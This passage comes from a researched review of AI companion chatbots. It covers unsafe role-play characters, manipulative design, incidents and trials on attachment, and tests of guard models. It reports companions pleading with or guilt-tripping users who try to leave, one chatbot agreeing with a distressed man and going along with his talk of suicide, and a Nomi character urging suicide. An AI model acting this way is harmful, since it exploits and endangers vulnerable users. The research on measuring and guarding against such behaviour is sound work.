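The audit does not identify the models behind the platforms. Wei and colleagues write that many platforms fine-tune an existing model to stay in character and allow sexual content, and that some let users choose the model. Character.AI is better documented. Sacra's *Character.AI pivots from models to product* reports that the company moved to open models after its founders left for Google in August 2024. Other services may conceal which models they run, as Muah.AI did.

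Even if all 16 platforms used open models, they would differ from the ordinary models in several other ways. Their characters always play a role and follow persona instructions that another user may have written. The builder may have fine-tuned the model or started from an uncensored one, and may have left out filters. Wei and colleagues tested the ordinary models without a persona, so the 47-point gap combines the effects of all these differences.

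Missing filters are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the platforms and the open models. The open models in the audit presumably had no added filter either, yet they gave unsafe answers less than 25% of the time. A good filter might still have caught many of the platforms' failures.

Persona instructions affect how often characters give unsafe answers. The rate for villains, sex workers and members of criminal groups was over 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Cruel characters were about 13 points above it, humble ones about 10 points below, and characters who were the user's friend about 4 points below. Characters on the same platform probably often share a model. If so, the instructions account for much of this variation. But a character who is the user's friend would still give unsafe answers to about 60% of the questions on an average platform, so the popularity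 of villains can't explain the whole gap.

The remaining possible causes are role-play in general, the builder's fine-tuning and the choice of starting model. A researcher could separate their effects by giving an open model such as Llama 3.3 the same characters, then fine-tuning it for role-play, then adding a filter, and asking all 5,000 questions at each step. If the characters caused most of the rise, a closed model with the same instructions might do just as badly. If fine-tuning caused most of it, open weights would matter more, because the original developer doesn't control that step.

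Builders may also have a commercial reason to tolerate unsafe characters. On 13 of the 16 platforms, popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of these. The largest differences were about 10 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that stricter safeguards might make popular characters less appealing. Alternatively, users may simply like villains and adult characters, and might like them just as much if they refused harmful requests.

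A platform could find its least safe characters without testing every one. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a character would be unusually unsafe, based on traits such as its occupation and its relationship to the user. The classifier scored 0.81 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The score probably overstates how well the classifier would work in practice, because the researchers left out characters that were only somewhat worse than average.

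The audit started a new chat for every question, so it can't show whether a character's behaviour gets worse over weeks or whether its users become dependent. A companion could answer all 5,000 questions safely and still pressure its user to stay when they try to log off. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) criticises most earlier research on companions for the same limitation, arguing that snapshots miss risks that build up through repeated use.

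### Manipulative design in five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues looked for pressure of this kind in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, which they selected in November 2025 for their large user bases. A researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds, covering sign-up, free use and paid use, and cancelled the subscription at the end of the last round. Two researchers then independently marked up the recordings of the second and third rounds.

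The researchers found 276 "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that distort information or choices in ways that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Of these, 87 involved information, such as hidden limits on "free" features, 100 involved choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", and 89 fitted neither category. The researchers also counted 171 instances of design or text that presented the character as human-like, for example by giving it feelings or a past.

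| App | Distorted information | Distorted choices | Human-like presentation | Response when the user said they would unsubscribe and delete the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | Mild guilt, then a description of the character walking away |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | Concern, and a question about why |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | A plea not to go |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | A picture of the character with a blank expression |
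| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | Concern, and a question about why |

A high count doesn't necessarily mean an app is more harmful, since an app with more features has more places for a dark pattern. The researchers also disagreed about some cases, such as whether ordinary advertising counts. The last column is based on one message to each app, and the same app might respond differently on another day.

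Much of what Rauh and colleagues found has little to do with the language model. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Replika's character keeps a diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Linky sends dozens of notifications a day. Of the 171 human-like elements, at least 67 were in the interface and 84 were in text or images that a model generated. The researchers could not tell which category the other 20 belonged to. A builder who replaced an open model with a closed one could keep the levels, the diary and the notifications.

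The walk-through covered only a new user's first experience. It shows what an app does to encourage attachment, but not how many people become attached or whether they come to harm.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied more systematically how apps reply when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

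PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The paper's abstract describes the 1,200 messages as "real farewells", but they came from the researchers' list, not from users.

In three other collections of conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and the share rose above half among some of the longest. If users of the five apps behave similarly, the chatbots would respond manipulatively to a goodbye in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations, and more often with the most engaged users.

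De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on the closed model GPT-4. Each participant sent a farewell, received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table also gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the app test. Those shares don't add up to 100% because some replies used more than one tactic and the experiment left out a rare tactic in which the companion ignores the farewell.

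| Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time the person stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something left to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
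| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. According to the abstract, manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, which evidently refers to the number of messages. The largest effect on time was about sixfold, or 82 extra seconds.

People who stayed did not enjoy themselves more. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger explained some of the extra messages across all five tactics. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in about 75%, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even just after the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

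De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit farewells to keep people talking. The apps' replies do have that effect, but it is less clear that the companies planned it. The two most common tactics were the two least effective, which would be odd if companies had chosen them to keep users talking. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI also host characters that users create, so a reply in which a jealous lover grabs someone's arm may simply be the model continuing a romance story.

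Chai had the lowest rate of the five despite its reward model for longer conversations. This is surprising if engagement training produces clinging chatbots. However, the researchers tested Chai through an API in 2025, and that model may have differed from the one in Chai's 2023 experiments.

These results are better evidence about persuasion than about dependence, because the participants were paid and met Jessie only once. A minute of curiosity is harmless to most people. A lonely person who encounters the same tactic every night might react more strongly, or might learn to ignore it. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to stop using an app, so a company that relies on this tactic could lose customers.

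### The Belgian man who talked to a Chai chatbot

In early 2023 a Belgian health researcher in his thirties, the father of two young children, died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza on the Chai app. He had become deeply anxious about climate change. His widow told his story anonymously in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), and the newspaper read the conversations, which he had saved on his computer and phone.

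The man's early conversations with the chatbot were fairly standard, but later ones were not, according to Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert who discussed them with La Libre. The chatbot almost always agreed with him and never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead, that it felt he loved it more than he loved his wife, and that they would "live together, as one person, in paradise". Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared his suicidal thoughts.

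La Libre's article said the chatbot used ChatGPT technology, but Belga and Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) both traced it to GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Chai did not have to remove any refusal training, because GPT-J had none. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had done all the work to make the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging".

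Open weights still made one difference, because EleutherAI could not set conditions on Chai's use of GPT-J after releasing it, as OpenAI had been able to do when Jason Rohrer wanted to expand his companion service. Chai had 5 million users by the time of the news reports. A filter like the one OpenAI demanded might well have caught the man's mentions of suicide, but it probably would not have caught the weeks of agreement and affection that came before them.

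After learning of the death, Chai quickly added a message with a suicide helpline that appeared when someone raised the subject. Its other co-founder, William Beauchamp, sent Vice a screenshot of the feature working. When Vice's reporters tried the app, it still gave dangerous information about suicide to a user who asked for help to die. Chai had added a warning without reliably stopping the harmful replies, which it could have blocked whichever model it used.

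It isn't clear which persona the man was using. Eliza was the app's default chatbot, but Vice found that users had made several others with the same name and different personalities. His conversations could therefore reflect GPT-J, Chai's training, instructions written by another user, or a mix of these.

### Nomi and Character.AI

In *Company creates AI chatbot that encourages suicide*, published by MIT Technology Review in February 2025, Guo (2025) reported that a chatbot on the companion app Nomi told a user, Al Nowatzki, to kill himself and gave explicit instructions. Nowatzki had talked to the chatbot, an "AI girlfriend" called Erin, for five months. The company behind Nomi replied that it did not want to put "any censorship" on its AI's "language and thoughts".

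The replies came during a story that Nowatzki had set up. According to Futurism, he told Erin that a rival chatbot had murdered her, and Erin began speaking to him from the afterlife and urging him to join her. A language model continuing such a story could easily arrive at that suggestion, but this doesn't excuse the failure, because a chatbot can't be sure that the user regards the scene as fiction. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case alongside another report that accuses Nomi of inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks.

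It is unclear whether Nomi is built on an open-weight model. Its chief executive, Alex Cardinell, told Digital Trends that the company has an in-house model trained on its own data and that many of the details must stay secret. That description could fit either a model built from scratch or an open model that the company trained further.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2024 after emotionally charged conversations with a Character.AI persona modelled on Khaleesi from *Game of Thrones*, according to Deng and colleagues' account of the lawsuit that followed. Character.AI still ran its own closed model then, so the same company had trained the model, built the app and held the records of every conversation. No outside developer's safeguards had been lost in building the product.

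### What incident reports can and can't establish

Saved conversations are good evidence of what a product did. In the Belgian case, they show that Chai's chatbot could agree with a distressed man for weeks and go along with his talk of suicide. The Nomi case shows that a companion could encourage suicide during a role-play. Both are serious safety failures, whether or not the replies caused a death.

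Such reports can't show how common the failures are. Journalists saw only a handful of conversations, and Chai's 5 million users may have had many similar ones or very few. Journalists also rarely cover people who felt better after talking to a companion chatbot.

It is even harder to establish that a chatbot caused a death. The Belgian man's widow and his psychiatrist both believed that he would have lived without Eliza, and they knew him better than any outside researcher could. But he had been in distress long before he used the app. About a year earlier, his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. His despair may have led him to the chatbot, the chatbot may have made his despair worse, or both.

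A suicide soon after chatbot use is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, an app with 5 million users would have about 450 suicides among them each year even if the app had no effect. The content of the conversations is much more informative than the timing. In the Belgian case, the content makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but one person's history can't show what would have happened without it.

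Incident counts also don't allow a fair comparison of open and closed models, because all three of these cases involved well-known companies with many users. If someone died after talking to a self-hosted companion, the connection might never become known unless a relative found the conversations on the person's computer.

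## Studies of emotional dependence among users

The best evidence on dependence comes from trials that randomly assigned people to different chatbots. In the largest trial, a chatbot that behaved more like a friend made users somewhat more attached over four weeks but had no detectable effect on their wellbeing. No study appears to have compared users of moderated and unmoderated products, so the claim that unmoderated chatbots cause more dependence is an inference from other evidence.

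### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking users how much they agree with a set of statements. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by MIT and OpenAI, used separate questionnaires for four things that are easy to confuse.

| What it measures | Sample statement or question | Scale |
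|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | 1 to 5 |
| Loneliness | "There is no one I can turn to" | 1 to 4 |
| Contact with people | How many friends the person saw or heard from in the past week | 0 to 5 |

Someone who relies on a chatbot emotionally, can't cut down and keeps using it despite harm would score high on both the dependence and problematic-use questionnaires. The problematic-use questionnaire also asks about lost sleep and neglected tasks, so it comes closer to measuring harm. Time spent is a separate measure, which researchers can take from the chatbot's logs without asking users how they feel.

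It is useful to measure use of AI companions separately from dependence on them, because the two can have opposite associations with loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey of older people in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, the more dependent ones were lonelier.

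Users' own words can be ambiguous. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, one participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The remark clearly expresses loneliness, but it may or may not indicate dependence.

### Adjusting how friendly a model is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues set Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to five levels of "relationship-seeking" and had people talk to it for four weeks. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and past experiences, confides in the user and expresses personal interest in them.

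As a language model reads text, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which change it step by step. Kirk and colleagues trained one extra list of the same length, called a steering vector. At layer 31, their program multiplied the vector by a chosen dose, λ, and added the result to the model's own numbers:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

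If one of the model's numbers is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.2, the result is 0.9 at a dose of 0.5 and 0.6 at a dose of −1. The model's weights stay the same.

To find the vector, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly and a formal reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the formal one more likely. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

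This method requires access to the weights because it changes the numbers partway through the model's calculation. The developer of a closed model could run the same experiment on its own servers, but outside researchers would need its help.

The researchers could have told a closed model to be warmer or colder, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example to talk as if they were close friends. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered Llama shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a trial, such drift would have blurred the differences between the groups.

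As well as making the model friendlier, the steering vector raised its score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its friendlier chatbots were probably also more flattering, like the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement.

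### What four weeks with a friendlier chatbot did

Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race, and about 400 people talked to the chatbot at each dose. They had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and dropout did not differ by dose.

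The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones, averaged over the month. All the ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference with a friendly chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
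| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Wanting to consult it between sessions, or acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |

In the first conversation, the friendly chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly chatbots slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging.

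Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month at every level of chatbot friendliness, and somewhat faster at the friendlier levels. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, they came to feel less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" and "wanting". Psychologists also see this split in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

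Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a dose of around 0.5 and were lower at the full dose, perhaps because people find an overly affectionate chatbot off-putting. Users might therefore become less attached to a companion made as affectionate as possible than to a moderately affectionate one. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the peak.

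At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. But people were about as likely to say goodbye to cold chatbots as to friendly ones, so politeness or curiosity probably explains some of the goodbyes.

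The friendly chatbots made no detectable difference to wellbeing. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and the friendly and cold groups finished with almost identical scores. The friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect also shrank over time. People who discussed their emotions ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

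Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 people who get a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the friendly chatbot also discusses emotions and the cold one discusses politics.

These estimates do not show how many people became dependent in the ordinary sense. The researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, so they would count someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly, even if that person did not lose sleep, neglect friends or fail to cut down. Because the schedule was fixed, participants also could not show the most obvious sign of dependence, which is using the chatbot more than they intended. The trial is still good evidence that a model's manner affects attachment.

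The effects could be larger outside the trial. Participants spent ten minutes a day with the chatbot, far less than the 75 minutes that Character.AI's users reportedly average, and they were a cross-section of the public rather than people who had sought out a companion.

### Other randomised trials

In Fang and colleagues' trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. OpenAI stated in its summary of the research that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, but the revised paper does not support that claim.

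People who used ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people worse off, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

Fang and colleagues' findings on attachment seem to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' because the two trials measured different things. Kirk and colleagues asked whether users felt sad when the week's conversations were over. That is much easier to agree with than feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot is distant, one of the statements Fang and colleagues used. Few ordinary users are likely to feel that way within a month. Changing a voice or a topic may also affect users less than changing the model's behaviour directly. In both trials, the version of the chatbot made little difference to wellbeing.

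Neither trial had a group that used no chatbot over the month, so neither can show whether having a companion is better or worse than not having one. A 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia comes closer to that comparison. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

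*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Habit isn't the same as emotional dependence, but the result is a reason not to treat every return to an app as a sign of addiction.

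### Why companions can look harmful when they aren't

Most other studies observe people who chose to use a companion chatbot. Lonely people are more likely to make that choice, and they report worse wellbeing whether or not they use one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that 90% of one sample of companion users were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students.

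Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the lonely people's wellbeing averages 50 and everyone else's averages 70. Then 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others start using a companion app that has no effect on anyone.

| | Lonely people | Other people | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the companion | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Don't use it | 120 | 720 | 67 |

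A survey would show users' wellbeing 7 points below non-users', although the app had no effect. If the app had raised every user's wellbeing by 3 points, users would average 63, still 4 points below non-users, and a helpful product would look harmful.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users. In the example, that would remove the false gap completely. In real studies, loneliness is harder to measure, and other reasons for seeking a companion, such as a recent divorce, may be missing from the data. Following people over time helps, but some may start using a chatbot when their lives are already getting worse.

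### Following users for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

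Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more intensely engaged at the start tended to remain so. Those who were more engaged a year later reported lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. This difference in time spent with others statistically explained most of the link between engagement and lower wellbeing.

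Zhang and colleagues estimate that intense engagement has a small effect on wellbeing through reduced time with people. Users who were one standard deviation more intensely engaged spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a fall in wellbeing of roughly 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw from others rather than the reverse.

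Nearly two thirds of the original users did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than the 439 who did. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had mainly sought companionship at the start were no more likely than others to keep using it, which would be surprising if companionship usually led to dependence.

### What Replika users write and say

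Yuan, Zhang and colleagues studied the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). They compared each person's posts from the year before their first post in a Replika forum with those from the year after. They made the same comparison for users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, users of voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI.

The researchers matched Replika users with people whose earlier posts were similar in activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. Software trained on mental health forums estimated how many of each person's posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thinking. The researchers then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This removes fixed differences between the groups and any trend that affected them all equally.

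Replika users' posts came to show more loneliness and more signs of suicidal thinking relative to all three comparison groups. The difference in loneliness arose mostly because loneliness fell in the comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47 on the paper's measure), while it barely changed among Replika users (+0.03). The result for suicidal thinking is more worrying, because signs of it rose among Replika users and fell in every comparison group.

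Some of this may have a simpler explanation. Yuan and colleagues collected people's entire Reddit histories, so only the "after" period includes posts in the Replika forums. People discuss loneliness and loss more in those forums than in a forum about ChatGPT. Someone's first post about Replika may also come long after they start using it, or during a crisis that prompts them to seek company online.

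The researchers also interviewed 18 users of Replika and other companions, who described benefits. Several valued a listener that was available at any hour and did not judge them, and one said it helped them reflect on their emotions at stressful times. Another, whose girlfriend had died, gave a Character.AI persona the role of girlfriend because its positive outlook resembled hers. Some interviewees also said they relied too much on their companion or withdrew from people. Most of the 18 came from online groups for companion users, which are unlikely to include people who tried a companion and found it useless.

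Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review, describes a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. It also describes Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended their companion's behaviour, so the company's control over the product can evidently contribute to the distress. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026), a study of 3,383 Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that discussion moved over the years from intimacy towards platform rules, technical problems and real-world consequences.

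In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) gathered 830 Reddit posts about chatbot "addiction", largely from Character.AI users. They found that people used the platform mainly for romantic role-play and storytelling, and less for companionship than is usually claimed. Some people who call themselves addicted may therefore be hooked on a story, as they might be on a game or a television series, without relying on any character for emotional support.

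### How strong the evidence of benefit is

Several studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which talking to one helped about as much as talking to a person. This is hard to reconcile with the UBC trial unless the relief is brief. A conversation may make someone feel less alone that evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later, just as the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial briefly improved people's mood.

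The benefits may also be greatest for people with the least company. In the Guangzhou survey, the link between companionship use and lower loneliness was strongest among those with the fewest human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and wellbeing was most positive among the loneliest people. A chatbot that doesn't help the students in the UBC trial, who were surrounded by potential friends, might still help a housebound widower.

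Self-selection complicates these findings too. Older people who can set up and enjoy a chatbot may be healthier or more outgoing than those who can't, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares similar users of moderated and unmoderated companions, or of companions built on open and closed models. Yuan and colleagues came closest by comparing Replika users with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users. But those products differ in purpose and design as well as in models and filters, and Replika is moderated. Zhang and colleagues began their surveys around the time Character.AI moved towards open models, but they did not examine whether the change affected users. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to ChatGPT and its safeguards, and recommend research on platforms with different levels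 of protection.

The argument that unmoderated products cause more dependence therefore has to combine separate findings. A builder can make a model friendlier, friendlier models increase attachment, and an operator who doesn't monitor accounts can't detect a user in trouble. Each step is plausible, but a moderated product can be just as friendly, since the usual filters allow affectionate messages. Removing those filters could increase dependence if sexual role-play makes users more attached to a companion, or reduce it if offensive replies make them stop using it.

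A trial could test this directly by giving volunteers the same companion with and without a particular safeguard, such as a limit on session length, and letting them use it as much as they liked for several months. Researchers could ethically withhold a break reminder, but not protection against self-harm. The trial would still miss people who run uncensored models at home.

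## Tests of the safeguards that builders, developers and hosts can add

The best-tested safeguard against harmful companion replies is a guard model trained on companion conversations. One model caught about three quarters of the unsafe replies in a synthetic test, but only about a third to a half of those in conversations with real users. Developers can restrict access to dangerous knowledge better than they can control how a companion behaves. Hosts, app stores and payment companies have paid more attention to sexual content than to users' dependence on companions.

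### Why general guard models miss relational harm

Most guard models are small language models. When the chatbot drafts a reply, the builder's software sends the guard model the recent conversation, the draft and a list of forbidden behaviours. The guard model returns "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category. The software can then show the reply, have the chatbot generate another or display a helpline number.

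General-purpose guard models learn mostly from examples of violence, hate speech, sexual content and self-harm. A companion chatbot that says "Your sister only calls when she wants something, but I'm always here" mentions none of these. Giving a guard better rules doesn't solve the problem. Liao and colleagues gave definitions of disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity to Llama Guard 3, which still scored zero on all four. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 23 out of 100 on control, 12 on infidelity and zero on the other two.

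CompanionGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3 that Liao and colleagues trained on failures from CompanionEval, their benchmark of simulated companion conversations. They cut each failed conversation at the first unsafe reply. For example, if a user tells her companion about a new running club, and the companion's fourth reply warns that the other runners will soon tire of her, the conversation through the third reply becomes a safe example, and adding the fourth reply makes an unsafe one. This trains the guard to detect the point where a conversation becomes unsafe. A guard trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 46% of safe examples, compared with 27% for the version trained on cut ones.

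The main measure of success was macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of the guard's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 30 replies are manipulative and a guard labels 20 replies manipulative, 12 of them correctly, its precision is 12/20, or 0.6, and its recall is 12/30, or 0.4. Its F1, which combines the two, is 0.48. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for 14 classes, the 13 kinds of harm plus "safe", so a rare harm counts as much as a common one.

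The test set had 528 unsafe examples and 329 safe ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores in the paper.

| Model, given the same rules | Macro-F1 (out of 100) | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 68.31 | 74% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.21 | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.87 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.43 | 71% | 36% |
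| gpt-oss-safeguard | 37.36 | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.20 | 16% | 3% |

CompanionGuard's F1 score for "unsafe" was 77, but that number alone is misleading because a guard that flagged everything would have scored 76. Its advantage over the large general models is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying the type of harm. It is still weak on manipulation (46) and disregard (24).

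The labels are also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them as the benchmark's judge, checking each conversation for one particular behaviour. When the same model acted as a guard and checked for all 13 harms, its verdicts differed from those labels in 28% of cases. Some examples labelled safe may contain a harm that the judge wasn't checking for.

### Results on real conversations

Liao and colleagues also tested CompanionGuard on two collections of real conversations. On the first, CompanionHarm, it caught about 32% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged about 8% of safe ones, judging from its scores. On the second, a set of Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit, it caught somewhere between 42% and 54% of unsafe conversations. On both collections, it did better than Llama Guard 3 given the same rules, but a builder who relied on the synthetic result would greatly overestimate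 how well it works on real conversations.

Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) introduced the Replika collection in *AICompanionBench* and used it to test 20 general-purpose models as guards. GPT-4o did best, choosing the right category for about 85% of the 2,123 conversations. Manipulation was the hardest category. Even for the most precise model, only 75% of manipulation flags were correct.

False-alarm rates varied widely between models. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations (90%), while a small Qwen model flagged only 3%. But the Qwen model chose the right category for only about half of all conversations, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't make it a good guard. Some models mistook fiction, such as a role-play in which a man drags the user away, for real aggression.

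Ren and colleagues selected many of the conversations because an earlier group of models had disagreed about them, so the collection is probably harder than ordinary chat. But one person assigned the final labels and revised them after seeing the models' answers, which may make the models look better. The definition of sexual harm also includes conversations that the user enjoyed. A builder who permits adult role-play would have to rewrite that rule, or the guard would block much of the role-play that customers pay for.

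### SHIELD and signs of over-attachment

SHIELD, the safeguard described in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025), requires no training. It is an ordinary language model with written instructions to watch for five problems: encouragement of over-attachment, boundary violations, abusive role-play, manipulation that prolongs a conversation, and encouragement of social isolation. The model reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then produces either a warning or a code meaning no warning is needed.

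The test of SHIELD used 100 synthetic prompts, ten of them ordinary technical questions. Five chatbots each answered every prompt once, which gave 498 usable conversations. A psychotherapist on the research team judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these (59%). It also flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate replies for which it returned a result (5%), so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms.

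The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When they named the five problems without explaining them, SHIELD caught only 30% of inappropriate replies. Llama Guard 4 caught none when the researchers used it instead of SHIELD.

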